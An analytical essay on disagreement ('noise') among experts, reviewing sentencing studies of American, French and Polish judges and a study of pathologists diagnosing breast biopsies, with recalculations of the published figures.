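Partridge and Eldridge used their last ten files to look for disagreements that a new rule might settle. They split the judges into two groups at random and gave each group a version of the file that differed in one fact, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or was addicted to heroin. In some cases they also asked the judges how a different fact would have changed the sentence. The judges disagreed about whether some of these facts should matter. In the case of a doctor convicted by a jury of a financial crime, 19 said they would have given a lighter sentence for a guilty plea and 24 said they would not. Yet the sentences varied about as much within one version of a file as within the other. Each group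 had only about 23 judges, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but no single rule of this kind looked likely to remove much of the disagreement.

### Would the judges have disagreed as much in court?

Partridge and Eldridge called their sentences the product of a game, and went through the ways in which it differed from a courtroom.

All the judges in a case read the same presentence report. In real life, different probation officers write up similar crimes differently, which should push sentences further apart, so using identical reports probably led the experiment to understate disagreement. But the experiment may also have overstated it, because some real reports recommend a sentence, and judges may follow recommendations from officers they know. The experiment's reports all carried the signature of an invented officer, James E. Miller, whose recommendations had no clear effect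 in the two cases that tested them. Partridge and Eldridge judged that identical reports reduced disagreement on balance, which seems reasonable but is only a judgment.

However, the experiment left out the sentencing councils, where Eastern District judges would normally have heard from two colleagues before sentencing. It therefore likely overstated how much those judges' actual sentences differed.

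The judges also never met the defendants. Partridge and Eldridge doubted that this mattered much. They reasoned that a defendant who made a good impression might get a lower sentence from every judge, and that a meeting would reduce disagreement only if it tended to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. This overlooks that judges, like the insurer's underwriters, may fill gaps in a written case with different assumptions. A hearing could reduce disagreement by filling those gaps with facts, but it could also increase disagreement, because judges may differ on whether a defendant's remorse is sincere.

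The most serious objection is that the sentences were hypothetical. A tough judge can be harsh more easily when there is no family in the courtroom, and a lenient judge can take a chance on probation when no future victim will suffer for it. Partridge and Eldridge accepted that the judges must also have taken less care than usual, and saw the handful of unlawful sentences as a sign of this. These effects would make the study overstate how much judges disagree in real cases.

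Partridge and Eldridge tested whether carelessness was causing the disagreement. A judge who has sentenced many similar offenders should be able to rely on habit, even when giving a paper case less thought than a real one. So if carelessness was the cause, experienced judges should disagree less about familiar crimes. They therefore looked only at the 32 judges who had started before 1969, and at the eight cases whose offenses were common across the circuit (leaving aside Vermont, which had only two judges).

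The disagreement barely changed. Sentences still ran from 3 to 20 years in Case 1 and from 5 to 18 years in Case 2. Even without the three harshest and three most lenient of these judges, the range in both cases was 5 to 15 years. For the butcher with the counterfeit money, it still ran from 18 months in prison to two years' probation. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that any exaggeration was probably not very strong and their results were a reasonably good approximation of what happened in court.

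The check is a good answer to the idea that judges differed because the crimes were unfamiliar to them. It does less to answer the objection about consequences, because the experienced judges also knew that no real defendant would receive their sentences. Answering that objection would take an audit in which the people deciding had something to lose, as candidates in a Polish sentencing exam later did.

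## A national survey of 208 federal judges and the guidelines that followed

The Second Circuit study covered three states. By the end of the 1970s Congress was considering a commission that would write sentencing guidelines for every federal court, and the Department of Justice paid for a national survey to inform the commission's work. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reported the results. Between September and November 1979, professional interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges and spent about 90 minutes with each. The main analysis uses 208 of them, probably because it needed complete answers from every judge.

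### Sixteen offenders described by seven facts

Each judge sentenced the same 16 invented offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. For each offender, the judge received a card with seven facts: the offence, the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, whether the offender had pleaded guilty or gone to trial, the amount of money involved, and one fact that depended on the offence. For robbers, this was whether someone had used a weapon and injured a victim, and for fraudsters, whether they belonged to a criminal organisation.

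Each fact had only two possible values, which were far apart. An offender had either a clean record or 12 arrests and four convictions, and the crime involved either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. Seven facts with two values each make 128 possible offenders. The researchers picked 16 in which the facts were balanced against each other. For example, the eight offenders with long records were no more likely than the other eight to be robbers or ringleaders. The difference between the two groups' average sentences therefore shows how much a long record matters.

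The 16 cards can show which facts the judges disagreed about. Partridge and Eldridge's real files were more lifelike, but the cases differed in too many ways to show this. Parole also doesn't complicate the judges' answers on the cards, because the interviewers asked how long the offender should actually serve.

The judges could combine prison, supervised time and a fine however they liked. Clancy and colleagues then divided the variation in the answers into three parts:

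| Decision | Features of the case | The judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

"The judge" means a judge's general severity, which produces level noise. "Interactions" mostly means that judges reacted differently to the same fact. For prison terms, the whole 34% is disagreement between judges. Clancy and colleagues say this column also includes interactions between the facts themselves, such as a guilty plea that helps an accomplice more than a ringleader, but in their calculation those fall in the first column, because the 45% covers every difference between the 16 case averages.

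The 45% would probably be lower for ordinary cases. Offenders at opposite extremes are bound to get very different sentences, and this makes the judges' disagreement look smaller by comparison.

Apart from general severity, the largest source of disagreement about prison terms was how judges treated different offences. Differences in how they treated robbery relative to fraud accounted for 11.7% of all the variation, and differences in how they treated a criminal record accounted for another 4.8%. One judge might give robbers far longer terms than fraudsters, while another with the same average sentence might treat the two much more alike. Partridge and Eldridge had looked for such patterns without success, but this survey had four times as many judges and a balanced set of cases, which gave it a much better chance of finding them.

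The judges differed even more over the rest of the sentence, relative to the differences between cases. The features of the case explained almost none of the variation in supervised time, which depended mostly on the judge. With fines, 36% of the variation came from judges responding differently to the amount of money involved. Evidently, only some thought that a $100,000 crime called for a much larger fine than a $1,000 crime.

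Clancy and colleagues also combined the three parts of a sentence into a single severity score, using each judge's own ratings of how harsh various punishments were. The share of the variation attributable to the judge rose to 65%. However, two judges who gave identical sentences could receive different scores if one thought five years in prison was harsher than the other did, so this figure mixes disagreement about what an offender deserves with disagreement about how harsh the punishments are.

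### What the judges wanted the sentence to achieve

The interviewers asked each judge about the main purpose of the sentence in four of the 16 cases. General deterrence (discouraging other people from crime) made up 33% of the answers, special deterrence (discouraging this offender) 23%, keeping the offender off the streets 18%, rehabilitation 15% and retribution 11%.

The judges disagreed about the purpose even when they had the same card in front of them. For a young robber with a long record who had used a weapon and taken more than $100,000, 30% wanted to keep him locked up, 30% wanted to deter him and 22% wanted to deter others. In 12 of the 16 cases no purpose had a majority. (Clancy and colleagues count 13, but their own table shows 55% choosing rehabilitation for a young first-time fraudster.)

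Where prison terms differed with the judges' purpose in sentencing, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms, and those who wanted rehabilitation usually gave the shortest. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Clancy and colleagues counted some differences that chance could produce up to one time in five, and the judges named their purpose only after choosing the sentence, so some may have picked a purpose to fit a sentence they had reached in another way.

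In a smaller group of 116 judges, beliefs about punishment, political outlook and region together accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Conservatives and Southerners gave longer terms. The 40% is probably too high, because the analysis picked the best predictors from a long list, which tends to exaggerate how well they predict. Still, these results make it unlikely that the judges differed only because they were careless with imaginary cases.

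### How many years apart were they?

Clancy and colleagues reported shares of variance but not how many years apart the judges' sentences were. The following calculation, which is not in their article, uses their published figures to work this out.

The analysis gives a "mean square" of 116 for judges and 12 for the interactions. These figures are in squared years. (In squared months, they would mean that judges typically differed by only a few months around an average sentence of seven years, which does not fit the other results.)

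The mean square for judges is 16 times the variance of the judges' average sentences, so that variance is 116/16 = 7.25. Part of it comes from the particular 16 cases and the moment at which each judge answered. The interactions have a variance of 12, and averaging over 16 cases reduces this to 12/16 = 0.75. Taking it away leaves the variance due to general severity:

level noise² = (116 − 12)/16 = 6.5

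The interactions account for the remaining variance of 12. Adding the level noise variance of 6.5 gives a system noise variance of 18.5, and the square root of that is about 4.3 years. Level noise alone is about 2.5 years, and noise from the interactions is about 3.5 years.

Brian Forst and Charles Wellford's figures for all 264 judges support this result. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* (2015), an article on sentencing guidelines, reports that the average robbery sentence was 8.7 years, with a standard deviation of 5.2 years, and the average fraud sentence was 5.2 years, with a standard deviation of 3.3 years. Combining the two gives an average of 7 years and a spread of about 4.4 years.

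Level noise makes up about 35% of system noise squared in this survey, compared with less than a fifth in the rough estimate for the Second Circuit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is based on years and the other on ranks. But a higher share makes sense here, because a national sample includes regional differences in severity, and a card with seven facts gives judges fewer details to disagree about than a full presentence report.

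The 3.5-year remainder mixes pattern noise with occasion noise because each judge sentenced each offender only once.

The data do give a rough upper limit on the occasion noise, though. Each judge's 16 sentences allow 15 independent comparisons between cases. Six of these, for the offence, record, amount, age, role and plea, account for 22.8 of the 34 percentage points. The other nine account for 11.2 points, or about 1.2 each, which is roughly what random variation would add to any comparison. The offence (11.7) and the record (4.8) are well above that level, but age, role and plea (1.0 to 1.5) are not.

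With the random part subtracted, judges' settled reactions to these six facts account for about 15 of the 34 points. The other 19 or so correspond to a spread of about 2.6 years. Occasion noise from one case to the next could not have been much larger than this. It was probably smaller, because the 2.6 years also includes settled reactions to weapons, criminal organisations and unusual combinations of facts.

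This limit doesn't cover a mood that lasted the whole interview. A judge who was irritable all afternoon would have given longer sentences in every case and looked like a severe judge in the data. So even the level noise may contain some occasion noise.

### The 3.5-year figure

The best-known number from this survey is smaller than these calculations suggest. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) wrote that the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave for the same crime differed by more than 3.5 years on average, when the average sentence was seven years. They did not explain how they calculated this. An article by the bank UBS, based on an interview with Kahneman, gives the average difference as four years.

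If sentences follow a bell curve, the average gap between two of them is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 4.3 years would therefore make the average gap about 4.9 years, well above 3.5 years.

Skew in the sentences could explain some of this. A few very long terms increase the standard deviation more than they increase the average gap. UChicago News reports that the average sentence in one case was 8.5 years, but at least one judge gave life. With a moderately skewed distribution (a lognormal curve with the same mean and spread), the average gap falls to about 4.4 years. Only a much more extreme skew would bring it down to 3.5.

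More likely, the three writers started from a smaller spread. SuperSummary's study guide to *Noise* gives the book's standard deviation as 3.4 years. On a bell curve, this makes the average gap 3.8 years, which fits both "more than 3.5" and the rounded "four". The source of the 3.4 is less clear. It is close to the 3.5 years that remain when level noise is left out, but that may be a coincidence. Since Forst and Wellford's figures also suggest a spread of more than four years, "more than 3.5 years" is best read as a cautious description of how far apart the surveyed judges were.

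Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also argued that noise in real courtrooms must be worse, because real cases are more complicated than vignettes. The evidence doesn't support much confidence in this. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* describes research by Diamond and Zeisel on sentencing councils in New York and Chicago, where judges recommended sentences for real defendants and knew that their advice could affect the outcome. Two judges on the same council differed on average by a third to a half of the mean sentence. An average gap of 4.4 to 4.9 years in the national survey would be 63% to 70% of the mean. Part of the difference may arise because council members worked in the same court and knew each other's habits, but the comparison gives no reason to think that vignettes understate disagreement.

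### Did the federal guidelines reduce the differences?

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, with support from both liberals and conservatives, and the guidelines took effect on November 1, 1987. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes how they worked. A judge scored the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal history, then looked up the two scores in a grid of 258 boxes. Each box contained a range of prison terms, with the longest no more than about 25% above the shortest. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances. The Act also abolished parole.

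A rule like this should reduce both level noise and pattern noise. It leaves a severe judge little room to add years, and it sets how much longer the sentence is for a robbery than for a fraud, the difference the judges disagreed about most in 1979.

No one seems to have given federal judges identical cases before and after 1987 to see whether this happened. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* found no study that used identical cases and followed judges over time. Researchers have instead compared judges' average sentences in courthouses that assign cases at random.

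Anderson and colleagues used this method and found that in 1986–87, two typical judges in the same courthouse differed in their average sentence by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell by about a third, but the gap in months fell by only a fifth because sentences were getting longer. These figures imply an average sentence of about 29 months before the guidelines and 35 months after.

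Differences in the time prisoners actually served probably fell even less. Anderson and colleagues compared the sentences judges announced and did not measure the effect of parole. Hofer and colleagues note that the parole authorities had guidelines of their own before 1987, which had already reduced these differences.

Hofer and colleagues also found that the sentencing guidelines had reduced differences between judges only modestly and unevenly. For some types of case the differences did not shrink, or shrank only in some cities, and some regional differences grew, especially in drug trafficking cases. Other researchers found worse results. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* summarises a study by Waldfogel of three federal districts, in two of which the average distance between a judge's mean sentence and the court's mean doubled.

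*Misjudging in Judging* explains that the guidelines became advisory in 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that treating them as mandatory was unconstitutional. Two later rulings gave judges still more freedom. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* reports Scott's 2010 study of what happened next, which used randomly assigned cases in Massachusetts. The average distance between a judge's mean sentence and the overall mean was 4.6 months before *Booker* (15% of the average sentence), 6.2 months after it (18%), and 9.0 months after the later rulings (26%). A later study by Yang, covering all the federal districts, found similar results.

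Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who has sentenced more than 4,000 people, observes that federal sentences have stayed mostly the same length since *Booker*. This is compatible with Scott's findings, because the average can stay the same if severe judges become more severe and lenient judges more lenient.

Large differences between judges remained in TRAC's data for 2016 to 2020. Half of the 159 courthouses had a gap of 16 months or more between the judges with the highest and lowest median sentences, and seven had no gap. In Philadelphia, the median sentences of the 23 judges ranged from no prison time to 64 months.

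The TRAC figures aren't directly comparable to the 3.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found, because TRAC compares the most extreme judges in a courthouse, while the 3.9 months is the gap between two typical judges. The gap between extremes also tends to grow with the number of judges. And TRAC included judges who had sentenced as few as 50 defendants, so some of the gaps will reflect which cases a judge happened to get.

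### What randomly assigned cases leave out

These studies measured only level noise, which accounted for about a third of squared system noise in the 1979 survey. They would not show whether the grid ended the judges' disagreement about robbery and fraud, so they may understate what the guidelines achieved.

They may also overstate it, because prosecutors affect sentences too. They choose the charge, which largely determines which box of the grid applies. If one prosecutor brings a charge with a ten-year minimum and another brings one that leads to five years, two similar offenders will get very different sentences even from judges who follow the rules perfectly. Comparing judges' averages cannot reveal this, because each judge gets a mix of both prosecutors' cases.

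The random-assignment studies suggest that the survey exaggerated how much a defendant's sentence depended on drawing a generally severe or lenient judge. The survey's level noise of 2.5 years implies that two judges' averages would typically differ by about 2.9 years, or 41% of the seven-year mean. Anderson and colleagues put the figure at 17% in real courthouses just before the guidelines. Some of the gap is due to geography, because the survey compared judges from all over the country. Real judges also had less freedom than the survey gave them, since plea agreements and lesser charges often limited the sentences they could impose.

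### A French experiment with identical cases

*Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?* (2021), by Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and two colleagues, reports an experiment of a kind that nobody had run on the American guidelines. In October 2017, the four researchers asked 312 first-year students at France's national school for judges to set monthly child support in 48 invented divorce cases. About half had a simplified copy of the Justice Ministry's non-binding guideline, which suggests an amount, and the rest had no guideline. Neither group knew that the experiment was about guidelines.

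Each case gave the number of children, the living arrangements, the parents' incomes, what the father offered and what the mother asked for.

The guideline reduced disagreement, but most of it remained. The average variance within a case fell 22%, from 1,048 without the guideline to 817 with it. The typical spread around an average award of roughly €149 fell 12%, from about €32 to €29.

In 13 of the 48 cases, the students disagreed with each other more when they had the guideline than when they didn't. The clearest increases came when the father earned much more than the mother and the mother had asked for only €150. In those cases the guideline suggested more than she had requested, but French procedure normally forbids a judge to award more than a party has asked for. Some students followed the guideline and others followed the procedural rule. The share of awards outside the range set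 by the parents' proposals rose from 3% to 9%. The published version of the study, *Do child support guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?* (2023), likewise attributes the extra disagreement to judges making different trade-offs. An organisation that adds a new rule without checking it against the old ones may create noise in the cases where the rules conflict.

The participants were trainees, and their answers did not affect any real family. The groups were existing classes rather than formed purely at random, although the researchers adjusted for small differences between them. A mandatory guideline might have had a larger effect, and real cases with more facts might have given people more reasons to depart from it.

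### Treating different cases alike

The usual objection to guidelines is that they make sentences uniform by ignoring facts that should matter. Justice Harry Blackmun put it more strongly in a 1994 death penalty case, writing that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness." Hofer and colleagues accept that giving similar sentences to dissimilar offenders is as much a failure as giving different sentences to similar ones.

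The French experiment is a partial answer to this. Students who had the guideline responded more strongly to differences in the parents' incomes, so the average awards in the 48 cases were further apart. The variance between cases was about 1,680 with the guideline and 1,220 without it. If the guideline had made the students treat different families alike, the averages would have moved closer together. People working without a rule can also treat unlike cases alike, because they don't know how much weight to give a fact.

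But a guideline can only do this for facts it includes. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* gives the example of a robber whose gun is unloaded. Suppose most judges would take two years off the sentence for this, but a new guideline ignores whether the gun is loaded. Robbers with unloaded guns then get sentences that are two years too long on average, which is a bias. The guideline also brings sentences closer together, which reduces noise. Whether sentences are fairer overall depends on which effect is larger.

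The article explores this with simulated sentences. It assumes that the right sentence is the average one before the guideline, an assumption that favours Blackmun's side of the argument. If that average is 8 years and the standard deviation is 6, a typical sentence misses the right one by a little under 5 years. If a guideline adds a two-year bias but reduces the standard deviation to 5, the typical miss falls to about 4 years. In the simulations, the reduction in noise often outweighed the bias.

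The equation for mean squared error gives a similar result for the 1979 survey. Suppose a guideline had reduced the judges' noise by 10%, from 4.3 years to 3.9. The square of the noise would have fallen by about 3.5, so the guideline would have reduced the total error as long as it added a bias of less than the square root of 3.5, or 1.9 years. That limit is large compared with the 0.4-year reduction in noise, but it depends on squaring the errors and on assuming that the judges' average was right to begin with.

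Deciding which facts should matter is harder. Hofer and colleagues mention an offender who is responsible for young children. Many people would think this a good reason not to send the offender to prison, but a childless offender who committed the same crime might reasonably object. If one judge takes the children into account and another refuses to, a noise audit will record the difference in their sentences. A guideline can remove that difference by requiring judges to consider the children or by forbidding it, and the audit would then find less noise either way.

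## A six-hour sentencing exam in Poland

Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student from Poland, works at the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. The Institute reports that he calls judges' answers about hypothetical defendants "cheap talk", because a judge can give any answer without consequences. He looked for a setting where the answers did have consequences and found one in a judicial exam that Poland had been running for years.

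*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) analysed the work of 232 candidates in a Polish sentencing exam. All received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a judgment in a criminal case and justify it at length. The result affected their careers.

### What the exam adds to earlier audits

The description fits Poland's national exam for future judges. The current rules are in *Obwieszczenie Ministra Sprawiedliwości z dnia 10 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), a notice in Dziennik Ustaw, the country's official journal of laws. Candidates write a criminal judgment on the first day and a civil one on the second, with six hours for each, half an hour less than in the study. They can consult statutes, legal commentaries and case law. The team that sets the exam may base its tasks on real court files. The examiners expel anyone who communicates with another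 candidate, so the answers should be independent.

A good score matters even to candidates who are sure to pass. *Egzamin sędziowski w 2025 r* (2025), a report from Krajowa Szkoła Sądownictwa i Prokuratury, the national school that trains judges and prosecutors, shows that 258 people sat the written papers that year and 176 (68%) passed the whole exam. The successful trainees then chose from a list of vacant junior judgeships in order of their exam scores, so a few points could decide whether someone started a career in Warsaw or at the other end of the country.

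Earlier audits required much less work from each participant. Even if the 90-minute interviews in the 1979 American survey had covered only the 16 offenders, each judge would have had less than six minutes per offender. A Polish candidate had about 70 times as long for a single file. The file also gave more detail than a card with seven facts, so candidates had less need to fill gaps with their own assumptions.

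The Second Circuit study by Partridge and Eldridge had already given judges full presentence reports, so the exam improves on it mostly by providing more time and higher stakes. The exam also avoids the bias that can arise when judges who agree to join a study differ from those who refuse, because everyone who wants to pass has to answer the question.

Uhl and Pickett see another advantage in the candidates all being at the start of their careers. When judges differ in experience, some of their disagreement may come from that difference, which Uhl and Pickett treat as systematic variation and not as noise. Their definition of noise is narrower than the one in *Noise*. An ordinary noise audit would count the difference between a harsh veteran's sentence and a lenient newcomer's, because the defendant gets one judge or the other by chance.

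The objection to paper cases still partly applies to the exam. The candidates had a strong reason to read carefully, but they knew nobody would go to prison because of what they wrote.

### How often two candidates would agree

The institute reports the types of sentence that candidates chose for one offender. An offender given a suspended prison term stays out of prison unless they break the court's conditions.

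| Type of sentence | Share of candidates | Chance that two random candidates both choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended prison term | 54% | 0.54² = 29.2% |
| Community service | 30% | 0.30² = 9.0% |
| Unsuspended prison term | 9% | 0.09² = 0.8% |
| Fine | 5% | 0.05² = 0.3% |

The last column adds up to about 39%, so two candidates picked at random would choose different types of sentence about 61% of the time. (The shares add up to 98%, but the missing 2% is too small to change the result.) If all 232 candidates sentenced this offender, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so pairs in a similar group might have agreed from 35% to 44% of the time.

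The 39% depends heavily on how finely the sentences are categorized. Only 9% of candidates sent the offender straight to prison, so two random candidates would agree on that question 0.09² + 0.91² = 84% of the time. That is almost the same as the Second Circuit judges' agreement about the young bank embezzler, whom four out of 42 sent to prison, and much higher than their agreement of about 50% on the butcher with the counterfeit money. So most of the Polish disagreement was about which sentence to give instead of immediate prison.

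But two candidates who chose the same type of sentence could still be far apart. According to the institute, fines varied by orders of magnitude and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Terms of six months and three years, for example, have a relative difference of 143%. The medians were much lower, at 33% to 67%, in the Second Circuit cases where every judge chose prison, but they aren't directly comparable because the Polish ranges describe the most extreme answers. The typical gap between two candidates must be smaller.

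Uhl and Pickett conclude that the sentencing ranges in Polish law unintentionally let judges treat identical defendants differently. Legislators set the ranges so that judges can take account of what makes a crime more or less serious. Narrowing judges' discretion by law may be hard. *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation*, a study of differences between Polish courts, traces unjustified disparities to this discretion, but argues that some of it is unavoidable because judges have to interpret the law.

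### One file, and perhaps two offenders

Uhl and Pickett give examples from two crimes. For a theft, some candidates dropped the case or imposed a fine worth about six Big Macs, while others chose four months in prison or 300 hours of community service. For a burglary, some chose probation and others a year in prison. The institute's summary does not specify whether the 54% who chose a suspended term were sentencing the thief or the burglar.

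Both crimes could have been in the same file. *Opis istotnych zagadnień występujących w zadaniu z zakresu prawa karnego*, Krajowa Szkoła Sądownictwa i Prokuratury's description of the criminal task in the 2023 exam, shows that candidates had to write a judgment on two people charged with burglary. The study may have used a different year, but a similar task could easily have produced one conviction for burglary and another for theft. A single year's exam attracts about 240 to 260 people, enough to supply all 232 candidates, which also suggests one file. If the study combined several years, fewer than 232 people sentenced each offender and the percentages are less precise.

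Each candidate imposed only one or two sentences, too few to separate level noise from pattern noise or to show how well candidates distinguish serious crimes from minor ones. Measuring either would require each candidate to sentence a dozen or more different offenders. The exam also can't measure occasion noise, because each person sits it only once.

Some of the disagreement may have been about the facts or the law rather than severity. Under the exam rules, candidates earn marks for establishing the facts and weighing the evidence as well as for the final decision. Two candidates who believed different witnesses, or applied different sections of the criminal code, could reach different sentences even if they agreed about how harshly to punish each crime. The American judges in the earlier audits started with an offender whose crime was already settled. The Polish task was closer to a trial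 judge's whole job, but this makes it harder to say which part caused the disagreement.

### Candidates and sitting judges

Some of the people who sit the exam never become judges. In 2022 the 238 candidates included 33 judges' assistants and 13 court officers with limited judicial powers, according to the school's *Egzamin sędziowski w 2022 r* (2022). Only 10 of these 46 people passed, compared with 108 of the 114 trainees from that year's main training course. So the candidates probably differed in ability, although they had similar amounts of experience on the bench, and some of the most unusual sentences may have come from people who failed.

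Weak candidates can't account for all of the disagreement, though. Suppose that 32% of the candidates in the study failed, as in 2025, and that all of them chose something other than a suspended prison term. Since 46% of all candidates chose something else, the other 14 percentage points must have come from people who passed. That is about a fifth of the successful candidates, and the share would be higher if any of those who failed had chosen a suspended term.

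It is hard to say whether sitting judges would agree more. They have more practice, but they work in courts with different habits, whereas most of the candidates had just come through the same national school. Experience made little visible difference in the Second Circuit. *Sed quis custodet?*, a preprint, reports that judges' intended sentences varied more than those of lay people. So there is no strong reason to think that the candidates disagreed more than sitting judges would.

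### Writing for the examiners

The correctness of the decision counts towards the score, so candidates may choose the sentence they expect the examiners to prefer rather than the one they would impose in court. If most candidates did this, their sentences were probably closer together than their real opinions, and the exam would understate their disagreement.

Other tactics would have the opposite effect, such as applying a rarely used provision to show off legal knowledge or picking whichever sentence was easiest to defend in writing. Playing safe seems more natural when a candidate's career depends on the result, but it only works if candidates know which sentence is safe. Uhl told the institute that a judge can be the harshest in a district without knowing it, because judges assume that their colleagues sentence as they do. Candidates may have wrongly assumed the same of their examiners.

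The marking could also serve as a noise audit. Two members of the examining commission independently score each judgment from 0 to 60, without knowing who wrote it, and the candidate receives the average. This produces hundreds of pairs of scores each year, each pair from two experienced judges grading the same long piece of legal work. Comparing the scores in each pair would show how much experts differ as graders. That is more relevant to grading a long report or legal brief from an AI system than how much the candidates disagree about sentences.

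### Time, length and written reasons

Candidates in the exam had six hours, a full file and a duty to explain their decisions, yet they still split between prison terms, community service and fines. Judges in earlier audits therefore probably didn't disagree mainly because they were rushing through imaginary cases. An organisation whose experts disagree about long and complex work shouldn't expect to solve the problem just by giving them more time.

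The exam doesn't show that long tasks cause disagreement, because nobody sentenced the same offender from a short summary. A long file could reduce disagreement by leaving less to guess at, or increase it by giving readers more facts to overlook or weigh differently. An exam board could test this by giving a random half of the candidates the full file and the rest a two-page summary, but it is unlikely to do so when the candidates' careers are at stake.

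The exam also had no group of candidates who sentenced without giving reasons, so it can't show how much difference the written justification made. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, explain that people expect it to help because writing makes judges think more carefully and having to account for a decision should keep them closer to the law. Some experiments support this. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, exposed judges in China to a stimulus that could bias their decisions. The stimulus had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away. A compulsory period of deliberation helped similarly, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from stopping to think.

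Liu's experiments measured bias, however. Writing reasons would also reduce noise only if the judges had been reacting differently to the irrelevant facts, and it would not settle their disagreements about the relevant ones.

It may also matter whether the reasons are written before or after the decision. Liu's judges wrote their reasons first, whereas Uhl and Pickett describe candidates who composed a judgment and then justified it. Someone who has already settled on a sentence can use the written reasons to defend it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges influenced by factors outside the law could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. In the Polish exam, a candidate who chose a fine and one who chose prison could each have written a persuasive judgment, and having to write one would not have brought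 their sentences any closer.

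## Pathologists reading the same breast biopsies

Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, also disagree when they look at the same slide. They do so even though diagnosis, unlike criminal sentencing, seems to have a right answer, since a piece of tissue either contains cancer or doesn't. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) measured how often they disagree about breast biopsies, of which American women have about 1.6 million a year.

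The researchers drew 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately including many that were difficult to diagnose, and divided them into four sets of 60. They recruited 115 pathologists from eight states, only six of whom had specialist training in breast pathology. Each pathologist read one set alone, with one slide per case, and knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. They had no time limit, and most spent 15 to 17 hours on the study. The researchers compared the resulting 6,900 readings with the diagnoses of a panel of three internationally recognised breast pathologists.

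### Agreement on the four diagnoses

The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of readings, but the rate varied greatly between diagnoses. "Over-read" means the pathologist chose a more serious diagnosis than the panel, and "under-read" means a less serious one.

| Panel's diagnosis | Meaning | Readings | Agreed | Over-read | Under-read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | Harmless changes | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | – |
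| Atypia | Abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | Abnormal cells that fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | Cancer that has spread into the surrounding tissue | 663 | 96% | – | 4% |

Pathologists agreed with the panel least often on atypia because it has no clear boundary with the diagnosis on either side. Tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous, and the four diagnoses divide that continuum into steps. A slide near the bottom of the atypia range is easily mistaken for benign, and one near the top for DCIS. DCIS also lies between two diagnoses, but its boundary with invasive cancer is much clearer, and pathologists diagnosed invasive cancer in only 54 of the 2,097 readings of DCIS slides. Of the readings that differed from the panel's diagnosis,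 88% were one step away.

As with the Polish exam candidates, agreement depends on how finely the answers are divided. The pathologists would have matched the panel 98% of the time if they had only been asked whether a slide showed invasive cancer. But the finer distinctions matter to patients. A woman whose atypia is misdiagnosed as DCIS may have unnecessary surgery, radiation or hormone therapy, since most women with DCIS get the same kinds of treatment as women with early invasive cancer, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Solving the breast biopsy puzzle*.

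### Caseload, workplace and breast density

Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Agreement was also higher among pathologists with a primary post at an academic medical centre (81%) than among those with no academic affiliation (74%), and higher in larger practices (78%) than in small ones (74%). These differences are clearer than the effect of experience on the Second Circuit judges, but they are small compared with the gap in agreement between atypia and the other diagnoses.

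Agreement also fell as breast density on earlier mammograms rose, from 81% in the least dense of four groups to 70% in the most dense. Elmore and colleagues doubted that dense tissue itself makes a slide harder to read, and suggested it may accompany the kinds of cell growth that pathologists find ambiguous. A woman's age made no difference to overall agreement, although pathologists over-read slides from women in their forties slightly more often.

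### Three experts as the standard

A disagreement with the panel is an error only if the panel was right. Its three members each first read all 240 cases independently, and they agreed on the diagnosis in 180 (75%). They settled the other 60 by discussion.

The members' first readings matched the diagnoses they eventually agreed on 90.3% of the time. Comparing this with the 115 pathologists' 75.3% favors the panel, because each expert had helped to set the standard. A fairer comparison is how often two people gave the same diagnosis. In each of the 60 disputed cases, at most one of the three pairs of experts agreed, so the panel's rate was at most (180 × 3 + 60 × 1)/720 = 83%. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, put the rate for two of the ordinary pathologists at 70.4%, with a kappa of 0.58. That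 rate is also a better measure of noise than the 75.3%, because it doesn't depend on the panel.

In their first readings, the panel members differed from the ordinary pathologists mainly over where harmless changes end and atypia begins. Of the cases that the panel finally called atypia, its members had initially under-read 8%, while the ordinary pathologists under-read 35%. The rates of over-reading were closer, at 12% for the panel members and 17% for the others.

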